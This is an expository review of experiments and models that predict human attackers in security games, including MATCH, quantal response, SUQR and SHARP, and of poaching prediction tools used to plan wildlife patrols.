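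In the two-target game, suppose β = 1 and A is the attacker's best response. If the attacker mistakenly chooses B, the attacker loses $3(1-c_A) - c_A = 3 - 4c_A$ and the defender loses $c_A - (1-c_A) = 2c_A - 1$, compared with an attack on A. More coverage of A improves the defender's result when A is attacked, but it also reduces the attacker's loss from the mistake and increases the defender's. MATCH raises the coverage until the two losses are equal, at $c_A = 2/3$. A is then worth 1 to the attacker and B is worth 2/3, so each side loses 1/3 if the attacker chooses B. The defender expects −1/3 from an attack on A. With β = 2, the coverage of A rises to 0.7. With β = 0, the defender must lose nothing from any mistake, which gives the maximin coverage of 1/2. As β grows, the coverage approaches the equilibrium's 3/4.

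MATCH is much quicker to compute than a defence against quantal response (QR), because its conditions are linear and standard software can handle them. It only partly avoids modelling the attacker, although Pita and colleagues present it as a way to do so. It needs the attacker's payoffs to find the best response and to calculate how much the attacker loses by each mistake, so a wrong payoff can lead to a poor defence here too. The value of β also depends on the units of the payoffs, as λ does in QR. Setting β to 1 treats a point lost by the attacker as equal to a point lost by the defender. This is natural in a game where both sides' payoffs run from −10 to 10, but arbitrary when one side's payoffs are measured in elephants and the other's in money. Of the defences discussed here, only maximin makes no prediction about the attacker.

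### The first contests

Pita, Jain and colleagues tested COBRA on engineering students, who played a pirate version of the eight-gate game. The main contest had 178 students and 2,480 games, and further tests brought the totals to 218 students and 2,960 games. Players started with $8, won or lost 15 cents a point, and earned $13.09 on average. Before choosing a door, they saw either the guards' positions in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or the exact coverage of each door.

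In three of the four payoff tables, a tiny mistake by the attacker could badly hurt the defender. When attackers were shown exact coverages in the most dangerous of these games, the equilibrium defence averaged −2.19 and one version of COBRA averaged −0.33. Under the same condition in the least dangerous of the three, the equilibrium defence did significantly better than every other defence tested. COBRA later beat it there too with different parameter settings, but the equilibrium defence's earlier win suggests that much of COBRA's advantage came from games where small mistakes by the attacker were very harmful to the defender.

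*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) first tested QR against COBRA and the equilibrium defence, with 40 players. Yang and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with seven payoff tables, ten defences for each table, and at least 80 people playing against every defence. Each player faced all ten defences on the same payoffs, so differences between players could not explain differences between defences. The defences came in random order, and players learned their results only at the end.

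QR beat the equilibrium defence significantly in six of the seven tables and beat maximin in all seven. With λ = 0.55, it also beat COBRA in five. Maximin's results varied least from player to player, and its worst results were generally better than those of the other defences, but it achieved this by guarding against choices that few people made.

QR had its own weak spot, the gate with the least coverage. Yang and colleagues then tested plain QR against the version that adds a bonus for that gate, using 80 players and four new tables. In two of the tables, the defender would lose at least 6 points if the least-covered gate were attacked. More than a tenth of players attacked it under plain QR and none did under the modified version, which performed significantly better. In the other two tables, the gate mattered little to the defender, and the two defences did about equally well.

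A badly fitted λ can do much more damage. Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, showed players only five past placements of the guards. They fitted QR to the first round of choices and got a λ of 0.12, far below the earlier 0.76. Part of the drop probably came from players misjudging the coverages, which appears in QR as random error. A defender who thinks attackers choose almost at random has little reason to protect the targets they want most. In one table, the plan based on the new λ cut coverage of a gate with a reward of 9 from 0.44 to 0.15. This made it the best gate for a perfectly rational attacker, and 9 of the 18 players attacked it. Versions of QR that allowed for anchoring averaged higher than COBRA in three of four tables, but with so few players none of the differences was significant.

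### MATCH against quantal response

Pita, John and colleagues then compared MATCH with QR in a much larger experiment, in which 363 people played 8,823 games. They first used four payoff tables from Yang and colleagues' work. The two defences were very similar on these tables, with coverage at any gate differing by at most 12.6 percentage points. MATCH won significantly on two of the tables, and neither defence won on the other two.

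They worried that a handful of tables could be misleading, so they generated 1,000 more and selected 100, ranging from tables where the two defences nearly agreed to tables where they differed greatly. They kept β at 1 and set λ to 0.75. MATCH won significantly in 42 tables and QR in 6, and neither won significantly in the other 52. If the defences had been equally good everywhere, about five of the 100 tests would have been significant by chance, split between the two. MATCH's 42 wins are far too many to be luck, but QR's six are only weak evidence that it was better anywhere.

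A poorly chosen λ does not fully explain QR's losses to MATCH. Pita and colleagues took 15 of the 42 tables that MATCH had won, fitted a separate λ to the choices in each, and repeated the comparison with 41 new players. The fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value that suited one game could be badly wrong in another. Even with the fitted values, MATCH won significantly in 8 tables and QR in none. Because all 15 tables came from MATCH's earlier wins, the retest cannot show how a refitted QR would have done across all 100.

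The deeper problem was that no value of λ can make QR rank the gates by anything except expected value. In the main contest, players' choices differed significantly from QR's predictions in 83 of the 100 tables, and after refitting they differed in all 15. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, took MATCH's success as a challenge to the idea of modelling attackers at all. They suspected that QR was right to treat choices as random but wrong to base them on expected value.

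### SUQR against MATCH

Nguyen and colleagues tested this suspicion with subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), which replaces expected value with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. For the main test, they chose 22 payoff tables in which the competing defences differed noticeably, and at least 45 online workers played each game. The same people faced both defences in every comparison.

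They also tried to improve MATCH in two ways. First, they measured the attacker's loss with SUQR's weighted sum, so that MATCH weighed mistakes as people seemed to see them. Second, they tuned β by trying 100 values between 0 and 5 and keeping the one that gave the defender the best result against simulated SUQR attackers. A third version combined both changes.

| SUQR's opponent and the players | SUQR better | No significant difference | Opponent better |
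|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| MATCH with the weighted sum, online workers | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with tuned β, online workers | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with both changes, online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Equilibrium defence, intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| MATCH, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| MATCH, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| MATCH, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

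SUQR, which models the attacker, easily beat the original MATCH, reversing the previous year's result. Adding the weighted sum alone made MATCH significantly better in 11 tables and worse in 3. With both changes, MATCH came close to SUQR, losing in 5 tables and winning in 3. Most of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from information about what attracts and deters people. A robust method can use that information almost as well, though a MATCH that borrows both its weights and its β from SUQR is hardly a defence without a model. Nguyen and colleagues still preferred SUQR, partly because tuning β means solving the game many times.

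Online workers are a poor substitute for trained attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts earned more than the workers on average in 34 of 44 games. Fitting QR to both groups gave a λ of 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. An extra point of expected value therefore made an expert about 2.5 times as likely to choose a gate, and a worker about 2.2 times as likely. The experts were more rational than the workers but still far from perfectly rational. SUQR had a higher average than the equilibrium defence in all 22 tables, even though its weights came from other people's choices.

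SUQR did less well against MATCH. It had the higher average in only 11 of the 22 tables, and was significantly better in six and significantly worse in three. Having fewer players would reduce the number of significant results even if the true differences were as large as before, but it doesn't explain the even split in averages. The case for SUQR over MATCH is weak against these experts. New weights fitted to the experts' choices put more emphasis on all three features, especially penalties, but Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a defence based on those weights.

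They were able to run that kind of test with online workers in a larger game, with 24 gates and 9 guards. SUQR still beat MATCH there using its old weights, which had been learned on eight gates. It had the higher average in 14 tables with those weights, and in 18 after they were refitted to 388 choices from the larger game. A defender who moves a model to a new setting can therefore expect it to lose some accuracy, but a few hundred observations may restore much of it. However, these were choices between known payoffs under known coverages, which are much easier to learn from than patrol records.

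### What paid games can show

These contests are a good way to compare defences under controlled conditions. The experimenters set the payoffs and coverages, and the same people usually played against each defence. If SUQR beats MATCH in such a game, the reason must be either chance or how people responded to the coverages. Most of the studies also removed the luck of where the guards happened to be by measuring the defender's *expected* payoff at the gate each player chose.

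But the same control meant that SUQR and MATCH both received the attacker's exact payoffs, because the experimenters had invented them. A real defender, such as an airport, has to estimate what a terrorist wants, and the contests don't show which defence a bad estimate would harm more. In most of the contests, players could also see the coverage of every gate on the screen. SUQR's weights describe how people combine numbers in a table, and a poacher who has to guess the risk from tyre tracks and gossip may combine those clues differently.

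The stakes were small. Yang and colleagues paid a cent a point. Pita, John and colleagues paid 15 cents a point on a small sample of games, and players who finished below zero owed nothing. A 10-point penalty is a much weaker deterrent than prison. Both Pita, John and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also discarded players who failed to choose an obviously best gate in two test games. This is a sensible way to exclude people who click at random, but it also removes some of the errors that a defence has to withstand.

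Yang and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory games differ from real security problems in both their conditions and their players. They argue that their methods should still carry over because they rest on features of human choice that many behavioural studies support, and they suggest starting close to the equilibrium and adjusting the parameters as data comes in. That is reasonable advice for λ or the weights, but it is less reassuring about the ranking of the defences, which changed within a year when a better model was introduced. The contests also don't test learning over repeated attacks on the same defence, since payoffs and coverages changed from game to game.

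### Quantal response as insurance

In August 2026, Rahman and colleagues gave a different reason for using QR. They argue that a defender should plan for slightly random attackers even without believing that real attackers follow the QR formula, because the plan also protects against many other errors in the model. They compare this to insurance because the defender does slightly worse if the attacker is perfectly rational, but better in most other cases.

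Their argument builds on their proof that quantal attackers split ties evenly. Let *T* be the set of targets that are equally good for the attacker at the equilibrium coverages *c*. The usual calculation credits the defender with the best result in *T*. Against a quantal attacker, the defender gets the average instead as λ grows and the other targets drop out. The equilibrium calculation is then too optimistic by

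$$\Delta = \max_{i \in T} u^d(c,i) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} u^d(c,i)$$

In the two-target game, the equilibrium calculation predicts −1/4 and an evenly split tie gives −1/2, so Δ, the difference between them, is 1/4.

Rahman and colleagues point out that a quantal attacker barely reacts to the tiny shift in coverage that, in the standard reply, lets the defender break the tie. To draw three-quarters of attacks to A, the defender must make A worth $(\ln 3)/\lambda$ points more to the attacker than B. With λ = 10, this means a gap of 0.11 points and coverage of about 0.72 at A. With λ = 1, which describes a less rational attacker, the gap has to be 1.1 points, and the defender has to cut coverage of A to 0.475, below even the maximin level.

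MATCH deals with the same problem without using probabilities. An attacker who is indifferent between two targets loses nothing by choosing either, so MATCH does not let the defender lose anything either. This may be why both QR and MATCH do so much better than the equilibrium defence against people, while the contests between them are closer. The two-target game gives an idea of the sizes involved:

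| Defence | Coverage of A | Result at λ = 1 | Result at λ = 10 | Result against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25, if the tie goes the defender's way |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| QR, planned for λ = 1 | 0.63 | −0.47 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Maximin | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With the QR plan, the defender loses 0.12 if the attacker is perfectly rational and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender gains 0.13 if the attacker is quantal with λ = 10, even though the plan assumed the wrong λ. MATCH protects the defender slightly better in this game, but the example is too small to show which is better in general.

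Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on simulated computer networks in which the defender hides a decoy and the attacker picks a machine. Their 16-machine network contains several identical machines, such as three servers with the same software flaw, so exact ties are common. The equilibrium defence left five machines tied. Its predicted result was −76.92, but its result against quantal attackers was between −77.41 and −77.45. When they rated the same flaws on an older severity scale, nine machines were tied, and attacks on some of them harmed the defender much more than attacks on others. The equilibrium calculation predicted −63.1, but the actual result was about −80.

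They varied both the λ that the defender assumed and the attacker's true λ from 0.5 to 50, in four versions of the game. QR beat the equilibrium defence in all 144 combinations. In the version with the five-way tie, its lead was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than one per cent of the total. They also report much larger gains, of 46 to 175 per cent, from a separate exercise with 25 settings of the game's costs and rewards. Each setting had its own payoff scale, and percentage gains depend heavily on where zero falls on that scale, so the consistent direction of these results is more informative than their size.

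The most useful test involved attackers who did not follow the QR formula. Rahman and colleagues fixed one QR defence, planned for λ = 2, and ran it against 18 simulated attackers. It beat the equilibrium defence against 12, roughly tied against 2 and lost narrowly against 4. It won when the attackers' errors followed a bell curve instead of the QR formula. Its biggest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who chose whichever near-best machine hurt the defender most. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against attackers who usually or always picked a single best machine. Defences planned for a whole range of λ values did only slightly better on average than the one planned for λ = 2, so a rough guess at λ was nearly good enough in this game.

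Simulation can show that a defence survives particular kinds of error, but the researcher has to choose the errors. When the assumed and true λ agree, QR must do at least as well as any other defence, provided the computer finds the best plan, because the attacker follows the formula the plan was built for. The cases where they differ are more informative, but Rahman and colleagues gave every simulated attacker the payoffs that the defender expected, so they did not test a defender who has misjudged what the attacker wants. They also did not run MATCH as a competitor. Their networks draw on only eight software flaws, and their range of plausible λ values comes from experiments on physical security. Each simulated attacker strikes only once, so the results don't cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

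## How do attackers change after success and failure?

Poachers return to the same forest and can learn from which of their snares worked, but players in most paid security games never get that chance. Here, an adaptive attacker is one whose choices change with experience, without any attempt to mislead the defender. Quantal response (QR) and subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) do not include this change. A defender can refit the model whenever new attacks come in, but each round of patrols in a park lasts weeks or months, and refitting cannot bring back the animals killed during a bad round.

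### Five rounds of poaching

*A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reported an experiment in which the same people attacked the same park five times. Players from Amazon Mechanical Turk played poachers setting a snare for a hippopotamus. The park had 25 cells and nine rangers, each of whom could protect one cell. A coloured map showed where coverage, the probability that a cell was protected, was high or low, and players could look up the coverage, reward and penalty of any cell. They could not see where the rangers would be, because the computer drew the positions at random from those probabilities. A successful poacher earned the number of animals in the cell minus a deduction for its distance from the starting point, while the defender lost the full number.

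There were four layouts, each with 96 animals. The animals were clustered in the centre of the park in one layout, towards the edges in another, and scattered at random in the other two.

Getting participants to return for later rounds was the main difficulty. Kar and colleagues paid them 50 cents a round, $2.50 for finishing all five rounds, and a bonus that depended on results, for an average of $7.60. Between 42 and 49 people started each version of the experiment, and about 38 played every round. The twenty versions took 46 weeks in total, an average of 2.3 weeks each.

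Each version tested one defence on one layout with a new group of players. The first round always used the maximin strategy, which needs no data. After each round, Kar and colleagues refitted the model to the attacks so far, computed new coverages and invited the same players back. For comparison, some groups faced maximin in all five rounds.

On the two symmetrical layouts, 75.2 per cent of players who had just succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52.45 per cent of those who had just failed. Cells counted as similar if they had similar coverage, animals, penalty and distance, even in different parts of the map. The rangers' positions were redrawn each round and players could see the new coverages, so the previous result did not help predict the next one, and reacting to it was a mistake in terms of expected payoff. A real poacher rarely knows the coverages, so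 a confiscated snare is useful evidence about them.

The gap between the two percentages probably overstates how much players reacted to their last result. Attacks on thinly guarded cells succeed more often, and the players who choose those cells may have steady tastes. Suppose half the players always choose cells with a coverage of 0.1. The others choose at random, meet a ranger 36 per cent of the time, and land on a similar cell next time in 30 per cent of cases. Then 71 per cent of successes and 45 per cent of failures would be followed by a similar choice, even though no player had reacted to the result. It would be fairer to compare only players who chose the same cell, because the random draw alone decided which of them met a ranger. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), an extended version of the study, added a new online experiment to measure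 how far past results affect later choices.

Players in Abbasi and colleagues' metro game showed a similar pattern. Those who had just collected stars at a station attacked it again more often than those who had met an officer there, at least where the reward was high. Adding one weight to SUQR for each outcome slightly improved its predictions. In the fitted model, a success raised the odds of staying by about 16 per cent and a failure cut them by about 62 per cent. But the officers moved between stations, so a player who met one learned something about where that officer would be next. Leaving may therefore have been sensible, which makes this result weaker evidence that people overreact to luck.

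### Early losses

When Kar and colleagues fitted ordinary SUQR to the opening round, the weight on coverage came out positive, which implies that rangers attract poachers. They proved that a defender who believes this should not randomise at all. Nine rangers would then stay permanently in nine cells and leave the other sixteen unguarded, and the defender would lose 4 in every attack on an unguarded cell with four animals. To avoid this, they gave SUQR and its variants an S-shaped probability curve, under which people treat low and medium coverages as lower than they are and high ones as higher. The weight on coverage then became negative.

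Two of the competing models were variants of SUQR. *Bayesian SUQR*, which the wildlife patrol assistant PAWS originally used, estimates a separate set of weights for each attack to allow for attackers with different preferences. *Robust SUQR*, developed for fisheries, also keeps many sets of weights, but it chooses the coverages that give the defender the best worst-case result across them instead of averaging over them.

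All three models (SUQR, Bayesian SUQR and Robust SUQR) did significantly worse than maximin in round 2. On the layout with animals near the edges, SUQR with the curve scored −5.26, while maximin scored −0.18 and Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, scored −0.1. SUQR had no clear lead over maximin on that layout until round 5. On the central layout, SUQR beat maximin from round 3 onwards, but its cumulative score passed maximin's only at the end of the five rounds. Robust SUQR beat maximin in the last two rounds on the central layout but did not make up its earlier losses. Bayesian SUQR did worst throughout on both layouts.

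A defender who can wait long enough might accept a bad start, but may have to start again when conditions change. Kar and colleagues mention Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, where the construction of an oil refinery coincided with the return of rhinos. Changes like these can make old attack records useless.

They attribute the losses to two causes. The models did not account for attackers adapting to their results, and the opening round showed players too few kinds of target. Maximin gives more coverage to cells with more animals, so coverage and animal numbers rise and fall together in the first round's data. This makes it hard to separate players' dislike of rangers from their liking for animals. It may be why ordinary SUQR, fitted to the central layout, gave a weight of 2.88 to coverage and −0.19 to reward, which describes a poacher who seeks out rangers and avoids animals. In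 round 2, the defender used these uncertain weights to choose coverages that nobody had yet faced.

Kar and colleagues argue that the problem was the kind of data, not the amount. They show that players had faced many more distinct coverages by rounds 3 to 5, and that SUQR improved in rounds 4 and 5. But each round also added about 40 attacks to a data set that began with fewer than 50, so either change could explain the improvement. Data from the groups that faced maximin throughout could help separate the two, because five rounds give about 190 attacks on unchanged coverages. If a model fitted to all those attacks still produced a bad defence, the amount of data would not be the main problem.

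The fitting method may have added to the losses, especially for Bayesian SUQR. *When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) shows that maximum likelihood can give extreme estimates when it is fitted to a single attack. Suppose two targets differ only in coverage, with one slightly above a half and the other slightly below. An attacker with a mild dislike of guards chooses each about half the time. If the attacker chooses the better-guarded target, the weight on coverage that makes this choice most probable is plus infinity, which describes an attacker who always chooses the better-guarded target. A single attack on the other target gives a weight of minus infinity.

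Fang and colleagues recommend starting with a range of plausible weights and updating their probabilities after each attack. For example, a defender might start out believing that weights of −1 and −20 on coverage are equally likely. If two targets have coverages of 0.6 and 0.4, an attack on the better-guarded one raises the probability of the −1 weight to 96 per cent, and an attack on the other lowers it to 36 per cent. In simulations, defenders who learned this way did almost as well as those who knew the exact weights, although they started with a good idea of what the population was like.

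Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, tried this kind of updating on the poaching data. It predicted the second round significantly better than maximum likelihood in four of six data sets, and about as well in later rounds. They did not test the resulting defences on people, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the early loss a better method of fitting the model would have prevented.

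### How SHARP works

SHARP keeps SUQR's random choice and weighted sum, but adjusts the sum according to how earlier attacks turned out. For each kind of cell β, meaning a particular combination of coverage, animals, penalty and distance, the defender first calculates its *vulnerability* in round *r*:

$$V_\beta^r = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}$$

Three successes and one failure give a vulnerability of 0.5. The cell's *attractiveness* $A_\beta$ is the average of its vulnerabilities over all rounds so far. It is 1 if every attack succeeded and −1 if every attack failed.

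Players never face most of the possible combinations. For a new one, SHARP takes a weighted average of the vulnerabilities of the five most similar combinations that players did face. A combination that differs twice as much from the new one counts a quarter as much. Kar and colleagues compare this to the "spillover effect" in psychology, in which people apply what they know about one thing to others that resemble it.

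SHARP handles coverage *x* with the same curve that the competing models used:

$$f(x) = \frac{\delta x^\gamma}{\delta x^\gamma + (1-x)^\gamma}$$

When γ is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, and δ moves it up or down. The score for a cell with φ animals, penalty *P* and distance *D* is then

$$(1-dA_\beta)\,w_1 f(x) + (1+dA_\beta)\,w_2\varphi + (1+dA_\beta)\,w_3 P + (1-dA_\beta)\,w_4 D$$

where *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly past results count. If *d* is 0, the formula reduces to SUQR with the curve. If attacks on a kind of cell have mostly succeeded, rangers and distance put the poacher off less and the animals count for more.

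Kar and colleagues illustrate this with a cell that has a coverage of 0.25, two animals, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4. Every attack on it succeeded in round 1, so its attractiveness is 1. They set δ to 2.2 and γ to 2.4, and use weights of −3, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.5. The curve turns the coverage of 0.25 into 0.136, so players treat a one-in-four chance of meeting a ranger as roughly one in seven. Without the adjustment, the score is

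$$-3(0.136) + 0.9(2) - 0.3(-1) - 0.5(4) \approx -0.31$$

With *d* = 0.25, the coverage and distance terms shrink by a quarter and the other two grow by a quarter, which raises the score to about 0.82. Kar and colleagues print slightly different scores, −0.29 before the change and 0.855 after it. With either set of figures, the odds of an attack on this cell, compared with a cell whose score has not changed, roughly triple. If every attack had failed, the score would have dropped to −1.44 and the odds to about a third of their original value.

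The value of *d* depends only on the number of rounds. With five rounds in total, it is 1/4 after the first, then 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. Kar and colleagues intended it to reflect how much of the range of possible targets players had faced, but it would still rise to 1 if a defender used the same coverages every round and learned nothing about others. Kar and colleagues also fitted the weights and the curve to the attacks but chose the size of the adjustment themselves, so the strength of people's reactions to success and failure is an assumption in SHARP rather than a measurement.

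### Adaptation or caution?

SHARP performed significantly better than all the models it was compared with in every round after the first. The S-shaped curve cannot explain its lead over the SUQR models, because they used the curve too. On the central layout, Kar and colleagues also tested a version of SHARP with *d* fixed at 1. This version performed better than SUQR but worse than the full model, so adjusting for past results helped, but adjusting too strongly in the early rounds reduced performance.

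That was the only part of SHARP they removed in a test with people. For attractiveness, they compared the plans the computer produced with and without it. Without it, the second-round plan gave no protection to several cells with animals.

This suggests a reason for SHARP's success that has little to do with adaptation. Attacks on thinly guarded cells usually succeed, so those cells become more attractive in the model. SHARP then predicts more attacks there, and the planner sends rangers. This spreads coverage more evenly, which would also help against attackers who never react to past success or failure. The round 2 scores on the edge layout fit this account. SHARP scored −0.1, close to maximin's −0.18, while SUQR scored −5.26, so most of SHARP's lead over SUQR may have come from not leaving large gaps. Blending SUQR's plan with the maximin plan would test this. If the blend did as well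 as SHARP, the defender would not need a theory of how poachers respond to success.

The 2016 extension compared SHARP with another model that learned from the results of past attacks. That model used *reinforcement learning*, in which actions that succeeded before become more likely. It did poorly compared with SHARP, so accounting for success and failure is not enough by itself. The extension also tested SHARP on wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, who know far more about poaching than online workers do but are not poachers.

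Caballero, Cooley and colleagues (2024), in *A Behavioral Approach to Repeated Bayesian Security Games*, designed defences against attackers who learn by *experience-weighted attraction*. In this rule from behavioural economics, people come to favour actions that worked and, to a lesser extent, actions that would have worked had they tried them. SHARP does not make a cell more attractive for having been unguarded if nobody attacked it, so the two models can predict different choices from the same history.

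### Getting better with practice

It is hard to see people improve over only five attacks spread across several weeks. *Adversaries Wising Up* (Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, 2016) used the metro game to study longer runs. Each of 191 players made at least 50 attacks on one metro map while the officers followed the same patrol strategy. Players earned a dollar plus a cent for each point.

The players fell into three groups according to how often they moved between stations. Those who moved in at most 10 per cent of their turns mostly attacked the station with the highest expected payoff per unit of time. The stations they attacked had an average rank of 1.2, where 1 is the best of the six. For those who moved in at least 70 per cent of their turns, the average rank was 3.0. Part of this difference comes from the game itself, because travelling takes time and so lowers the payoff of attacking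 another station.

Over the 50 attacks, players moved around less and chose the best station more often. When Abbasi and colleagues refitted QR every ten attacks, its rationality parameter λ rose. Settling on the best station makes an attacker more predictable to a defender who uses expected payoffs. The reaction to luck in the poaching game has the opposite effect when it leads an attacker to abandon a good cell after one failure.

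Steady improvement by attackers may also do fairly limited harm, since a defender in the two-target game loses little by planning for a lower λ than the attackers have reached. The loss could be larger in games with more targets, particularly if the defender has left a valuable target open, expecting attackers to overlook it.

Updating the model helped most with the group of players who moved least, cutting SUQR's typical error in predicting each station's share of attacks from 0.35 to 0.17. For the group that moved most, the error rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28. Across all players, updating made little difference, and a psychological model of memory, of a kind that researchers also apply to hackers, predicted about as well as SUQR. Players were learning a fixed patrol strategy, so the experiment does not show how they would cope with one that the defender keeps revising.

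### Attackers with out-of-date information

When a defender does revise the patrols, attackers may take time to notice. Fang and colleagues built this delay into a model they call a *green security game*, designed for poaching and illegal fishing. In round *t*, attackers respond to a mixture of recent coverages:

$$\eta^t = \alpha_0 c^t + \alpha_1 c^{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_\Gamma c^{t-\Gamma}$$

Here $c^t$ is the current list of coverages, Γ is how many earlier rounds the attackers remember, and the weights α sum to 1. The attackers choose targets by SUQR, using η in place of the true coverages. If $\alpha_0$ is 1, they know the current defence perfectly, as in an ordinary security game.

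Fang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of planning around the delay with the example of a ranger who protects two equally valuable areas. All last year, she guarded each area half the time. Every two weeks, the poachers check what she has been doing and respond to it. If she carries on as before, she catches half the snares. Suppose she instead spends all of the first half of January in the first area. The poachers still expect an even split, so they put half their snares there, and she catches those. By mid-January, they have noticed the change and put all their snares in the second area. She moves there too and catches them all, averaging 75 per cent over the month.

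The same approach works in the two-target game, where the equilibrium defence gives −1/4. Suppose attackers choose a best response to last month's coverages, and the guard alternates between a month at A and a month at B. The attackers go to B after the guard's month at A, and to A after the guard's month at B, so they meet the guard each time. Once the cycle is under way, the defender loses nothing. But an attacker who notices the alternation goes to the unguarded target every time, and the defender loses 1 per attack. Maximin would have limited the loss to 1/2. Fang and colleagues expect the poachers in their own example to adapt further.

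A defender who plans only for the current round and the next can keep postponing a good move. Fang and colleagues describe a poacher who always goes to whichever area had no guard in the previous round. Suppose the defender has been guarding the first area and would get 100 for catching the poacher in the second, 3 for missing the poacher there and 2 for a catch in the first. Waiting one round and then guarding the second area gives 3 + 100, while guarding it immediately and then returning to the first gives 100 + 2. The defender therefore waits, and because the calculation is the same in the next round, keeps waiting until the last one and averages little more than 3 per round. Alternating between the areas would average 51. One remedy is to give future rounds less weight, which makes the immediate catch worth more than the postponed one.

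A simpler remedy is to repeat a short cycle of defences, which is also easier for guards to follow. Fang and colleagues proved a limit on how far the best cycle can fall short of the best possible plan when attackers respond only to the previous round. Over 100 rounds, for example, the best cycle of four defences achieves at least 69 per cent of that plan's value after payoffs are normalised.

In simulations with up to 100 attackers and ten targets, planned changes in the defence significantly beat both a constant defence and one planned only for the current round, as long as attackers gave less than half their weight to current coverages. With perfectly informed attackers, all the methods did about equally well. A cycle of defences also has no advantage over a constant defence if it is too short for the attackers' memory. If attackers give equal weight to the last two rounds and the defender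 alternates between two defences, the attackers always believe the coverage is the average of the two. Their behaviour therefore never changes, and over a full cycle the defender does exactly as well as by using the average defence every round.

Underestimating the attackers' memory was worse for the defender than overestimating it. When Fang and colleagues assumed a memory of three rounds and the true length was one or two, planning still beat the simpler defences by a wide margin. When it was four, attackers could exploit the plan, so Fang and colleagues advise overestimating memory when in doubt. They assumed that the defender knew the weights α and that all attackers shared them, and left learning the weights from attack records to future work. The weights cannot be estimated from Kar and colleagues' experiment, because its players always saw the current coverages on the map.

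## How have these methods fared against real offenders?

Most of the field evidence on attacker models comes from wildlife parks, because poaching is common and rangers record what they find. Economists have run randomised trials of police checkpoints and market inspections. Those trials give better evidence about how offenders respond to enforcement, but they did not use the attacker models described so far. At airports and ports, attacks are so rare that hardly any direct evidence exists.

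### From patrol records to predictions

To build a poaching predictor, researchers divide a park into one-square-kilometre cells. For each cell and period, they record how far rangers patrolled and whether they found snares or other signs of poaching. They add landscape features, such as animal density, slope and the distance to rivers, roads and villages. A program then learns which combinations are associated with poaching and predicts where it will happen next. The wildlife patrol assistant PAWS previously used subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) but now uses other predictors.

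The records contain only the poaching that rangers detect. A wire snare can cost as little as 50 cents to make, according to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018), and poachers hide it well. Xu, Perrault and colleagues cite an estimate in *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) that rangers remove only about a tenth of all snares. When rangers find a snare in a cell, somebody has certainly been poaching there, but when they find nothing, they may have missed one.

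Missed snares also distort where poaching appears to occur. Suppose poachers set snares in 20 per cent of both heavily and lightly patrolled cells. Rangers find signs of poaching in half of the affected cells that they patrol heavily and a tenth of those they patrol lightly. The records will show poaching in 10 per cent of the heavily patrolled cells and 2 per cent of the others. A program that does not correct for this will estimate that poachers prefer places with rangers. It will then send the rangers back to the same places, and next year's records will have the same gap.

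Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, tried to correct for this by modelling the poachers' choices and the rangers' searches separately. In their model, the probability that rangers find signs of poaching in cell *i* is

$$a_i \times c_i \times d_i$$

where $a_i$ is the probability of an attack, $c_i$ is the coverage, and $d_i$ is the probability that rangers who patrol the cell notice signs of an attack. The attack probability depends on the coverage, the landscape and whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period. Unlike SUQR, which divides a known number of attacks among the targets, CAPTURE gives each cell its own probability, so the defender need not know how many poachers there are. It predicted poaching better than SUQR on twelve years of records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park.

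Rangers' records mostly reflect the product of the probability of an attack and the probability of detecting it. With the same coverage, a 20 per cent chance of attack and a 50 per cent chance of detection produce as many finds as a 100 per cent chance of attack and a 10 per cent chance of detection. Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, report that CAPTURE sometimes predicted almost certain attacks on 80 per cent of the cells. They suspect that the fitting procedure matched the rangers' finds reasonably well but got the attacks themselves wrong. The model also took about six hours to run, which made it impractical for rangers with little computing power.

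Their replacement, INTERCEPT, combines five models built from decision trees, without relying on a theory of how poachers choose. The trees sort cells by a series of simple questions about features such as animal density or distance to a road, and INTERCEPT predicts an attack when most of the five models do. On the 2015 records, 63 per cent of the cells where INTERCEPT predicted an attack had recorded poaching, compared with 13 per cent for CAPTURE. However, INTERCEPT identified only 41 per cent of the cells with recorded poaching, while CAPTURE identified 63 per cent. These scores probably overstate the performance of all the models slightly. Kar and colleagues removed about a tenth of the test data because cells with the same features and patrol level had different outcomes in the training data.

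In INTERCEPT's training data, a cell was labelled "attackable" if rangers had found any sign of poaching there at any time in the training years. This produces a good map of where poaching happens, but it ignores the order of events and so loses most of what the records could show about how poachers respond to patrols.

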